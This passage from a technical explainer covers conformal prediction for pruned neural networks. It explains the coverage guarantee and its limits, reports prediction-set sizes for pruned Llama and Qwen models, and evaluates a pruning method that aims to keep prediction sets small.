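The guarantee holds because, if the new example comes from the same source as the 1,024 others, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,025 positions in the joint ranking. The set misses the true label only if the score lands in one of the last 102 positions, and the probability of that is just under 10%.

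This argument holds for any pruned network, even a poor one, at any sparsity, as long as engineers fix the network before they use the held-out examples. All 1,025 scores must also come from the same network, so keeping the dense network's cut-off after switching to a sparse one voids the guarantee. Keeping a confidence threshold after the switch can similarly change decisions.

A poor network needs larger sets to reach its coverage. If it cannot tell labels apart, it often gives true labels low probabilities, so the cut-off rises and many wrong labels enter the sets. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* reports a random baseline on AG News with 89.9% coverage, but its average set held 3.74 of the four news topics, which is almost useless. Set size thus measures how well the network separates the correct label from the others, which ECE does not measure.

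The guarantee is also an average over all inputs, so coverage could be 95% for common cases and 50% for rare ones. The guarantee does not apply separately to sets with a single label, which a system might accept automatically. Suppose 80% of inputs get one label, which is right 88% of the time, and the other 20% get larger sets, which contain the right label 98% of the time. Coverage is 90% overall, but 12% of the automatically accepted answers are wrong.

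The counting argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that every order of the held-out and new examples is equally likely. This condition fails when the new images are corrupted and the held-out images are clean. The network tends to give the true labels of corrupted images lower probabilities, so more scores exceed the cut-off and coverage can fall below 90%. Drawing the held-out examples from equally corrupted images would restore coverage.

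No such correction exists for an input of an unknown class, because no set of known labels can contain the correct one. The size of the set may not reveal the problem either, because a network that is highly confident about an unknown input will typically produce a set with only one label. Conformal prediction over known labels therefore does not replace OOD detection.

### Set sizes of pruned language models

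Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?*, used conformal prediction to compare 12 language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, before and after compression. The five tasks, which include exam questions and reading comprehension, all use multiple-choice questions with six options. Each task has 2,000 questions, half for finding the cut-off and half for testing, and the target coverage is 90%.

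Three of the pruning methods set half of the individual weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda also considers how strong the signals are that reach each weight, and SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to keep each layer's output close to the original. The average set sizes were as follows, with accuracy in brackets:

| Model | Dense | SparseGPT | Wanda | Magnitude pruning |
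|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 3.09 (47.1%) | 3.48 (34.1%) | 3.58 (31.1%) | 4.55 (25.0%) |
| Llama-2 70B | 2.17 (72.5%) | 2.44 (65.3%) | 2.42 (66.6%) | 2.73 (60.6%) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.45 (66.3%) | 3.01 (47.3%) | 2.94 (43.7%) | 4.18 (25.8%) |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.92 (77.6%) | 2.33 (65.2%) | 2.29 (64.9%) | 2.98 (55.8%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.68 (70.4%) | 2.73 (64.1%) | 2.83 (63.4%) | 3.54 (29.8%) |

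Two of the six options are always "I don't know" and "None of the above", and the right answer is always one of the other four. A model that ruled out these two and guessed among the rest would need prediction sets of about 3.6 labels on average for 90% coverage. After pruning with Wanda, Llama-2 7B's sets were about that large, so they gave almost no information about which of the four answers was right.

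Pruning enlarged the average set less in larger models. Wanda added 0.49 labels to the average set of Llama-2 7B but only 0.25 to that of Llama-2 70B. The gap was wider under structured pruning at 20% sparsity, which the benchmark also includes. LLM-Pruner, which removes connected groups of weights, increased the average set of Llama-2 7B from 3.09 to 5.74 labels, but that of Llama-3.1 70B only from 1.92 to 2.13.

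Tong and colleagues conclude that accuracy and uncertainty often change independently under compression. For example, pruning Llama-3.1 8B with Wanda lowered its accuracy on exam questions from 62.9% to 46.0%, but the average prediction set grew only from 2.98 to 3.09 labels.

This example is weaker than it looks, because each set size is the average of two versions of conformal prediction, which hides most of the increase found with the first. The first version uses the probability of the true label, as in the steps above. The second adds up the probabilities of the true label and all labels ranked above it. With the first version, the sets grew from 2.54 to 2.89 labels. With the second, they shrank from 3.42 to 3.29, partly because the dense model's sets were larger than necessary, with a coverage of 93.5% instead of 90%.

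The benchmark also finds that set size can jump at a certain sparsity instead of growing steadily. On reading comprehension, using only the probability of the true label, Llama-3.1 8B developed as follows under Wanda:

| Sparsity | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average set size | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Accuracy | 87.0% | 86.7% | 86.1% | 83.9% | 81.1% | 61.8% |

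The largest jump in set size coincides with the collapse in accuracy, so an accuracy test would also have revealed the problem. The step from 30% to 40% sparsity is more informative because accuracy fell by less than three points while the number of wrong or unnecessary labels beyond the first roughly doubled. Testing several sparsities, as Tong and colleagues recommend, shows how close a model is to a jump in set size.

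Some of the benchmark's results need caution, and small differences in set size mean little. Qwen3 8B pruned with SliceGPT had an ideal average set size of exactly 1.00, but its coverage was only about 12%. Even the dense Qwen3 32B reached only 65% coverage on exam questions. The procedure should give about 90% coverage for any model when applied correctly, so something must have gone wrong in these runs. Accuracy should also be the same for both versions of conformal prediction, but for Llama-3.1 8B it differs by as much as seven points.

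### Pruning for smaller sets

Since the held-out examples take care of coverage, pruning can aim at small sets instead. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* adds a term to the importance that an existing method, such as Wanda or SparseGPT, assigns to each weight. If s is the conformal score of the true label y for input x, the term for weight θ_j is

$$I_{\text{cal}}(\theta_j) = \theta_j^2\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial s(x,y)}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2\right].$$

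Removing a weight sets it to zero, so the score changes by approximately the weight's value times the gradient. The term averages the square of this change over labelled examples. A weight that strongly affects the scores is then more likely to be kept, even if it is small.

Stable scores are meant to keep the sets small. If pruning changes each score by at most ε, the cut-off rises by at most ε and a wrong label's score falls by at most ε, so only labels whose original score was within 2ε of the old cut-off can newly enter a set. The bound doesn't guarantee a small ε, especially at high sparsity, where removing many weights at once can have effects that single-weight estimates miss.

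The full procedure keeps the data for each step separate:

1. Compute the new term on 1,024 labelled pruning examples.
2. Combine it with the importance from the existing method, using a weight λ of 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 for the new term, and prune one model for each λ.
3. On 1,024 other examples, choose the model with the smallest sets among those that lose at most two points of accuracy relative to λ = 0 and reach at least 88% coverage.
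4. Fix this model, and only then compute the final cut-off on another 1,024 examples.

The main experiments pruned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and used it to classify texts. At 50% sparsity, coverage was between 90.0% and 90.2% throughout, so the set sizes are comparable. Accuracy is again in brackets:

| Dataset | SparseGPT | With the new term | Wanda | With the new term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
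| DBpedia-14 (14 classes) | 10.1 (34.7%) | 8.6 (36.6%) | 11.2 (31.0%) | 9.0 (29.5%) |
| Banking77 (77 classes) | 36.7 (32.7%) | 32.1 (35.1%) | 39.8 (28.2%) | 34.2 (31.6%) |
| CLINC150 (150 classes) | 68.9 (29.2%) | 61.7 (32.6%) | 73.4 (24.7%) | 64.8 (28.6%) |

Sets became 10% to 20% smaller, and accuracy improved in five of the six comparisons. With the new term, SparseGPT produced smaller sets in 13 of the 15 combinations of five datasets and three sparsities. The sets are still too large for most purposes, because a set of 8.6 out of 14 possible categories leaves a person to choose among more than half of them.

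A control experiment shows that the gain has little to do with conformal scores. On DBpedia-14, combining Wanda with ordinary supervised gradients reduced the average set from 11.2 to 9.2 labels, compared with 9.0 for the new term. The 0.2-label difference is within the margin of error, and ordinary gradients gave much better accuracy (35.2% compared with 29.7%).

The similarity is unsurprising because, when the score is −log p for the true label, its gradient is the gradient of the usual training loss. Both methods then use the weight times the gradient, and differ mainly in whether they average its square or its absolute value. The control covers only Wanda, so it does not show how much of SparseGPT's improvement, from 10.1 to 8.6, would also have occurred with ordinary gradients.

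A more specific version does better by also computing gradients for wrong labels whose scores lie near the cut-off, because these are the labels most likely to enter or leave a set. This reduced the average set to 8.4 labels with Wanda and 7.8 with SparseGPT. With Wanda, accuracy was still three points below that of ordinary gradients, and pruning took 69 minutes instead of eight. Pruning happens only once, and the finished model runs no slower.

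The new term reversed only part of the damage in two other models. On DBpedia-14, removing half of Llama-3 8B's weights with SparseGPT raised its average set size from 4.5 to 8.9 labels, and the new term lowered it to 7.2, undoing about two fifths of the increase. In RoBERTa-base, a much smaller text model with a dense accuracy of 96.3%, magnitude pruning raised the average from 1.43 to 2.31 labels, and the new term lowered it to 1.88, undoing about half of the increase. Even after pruning, RoBERTa's sets were about half as large as those of the dense Llama-3, so for a fixed list of categories, choosing a suitable model can matter more than choosing a pruning method.
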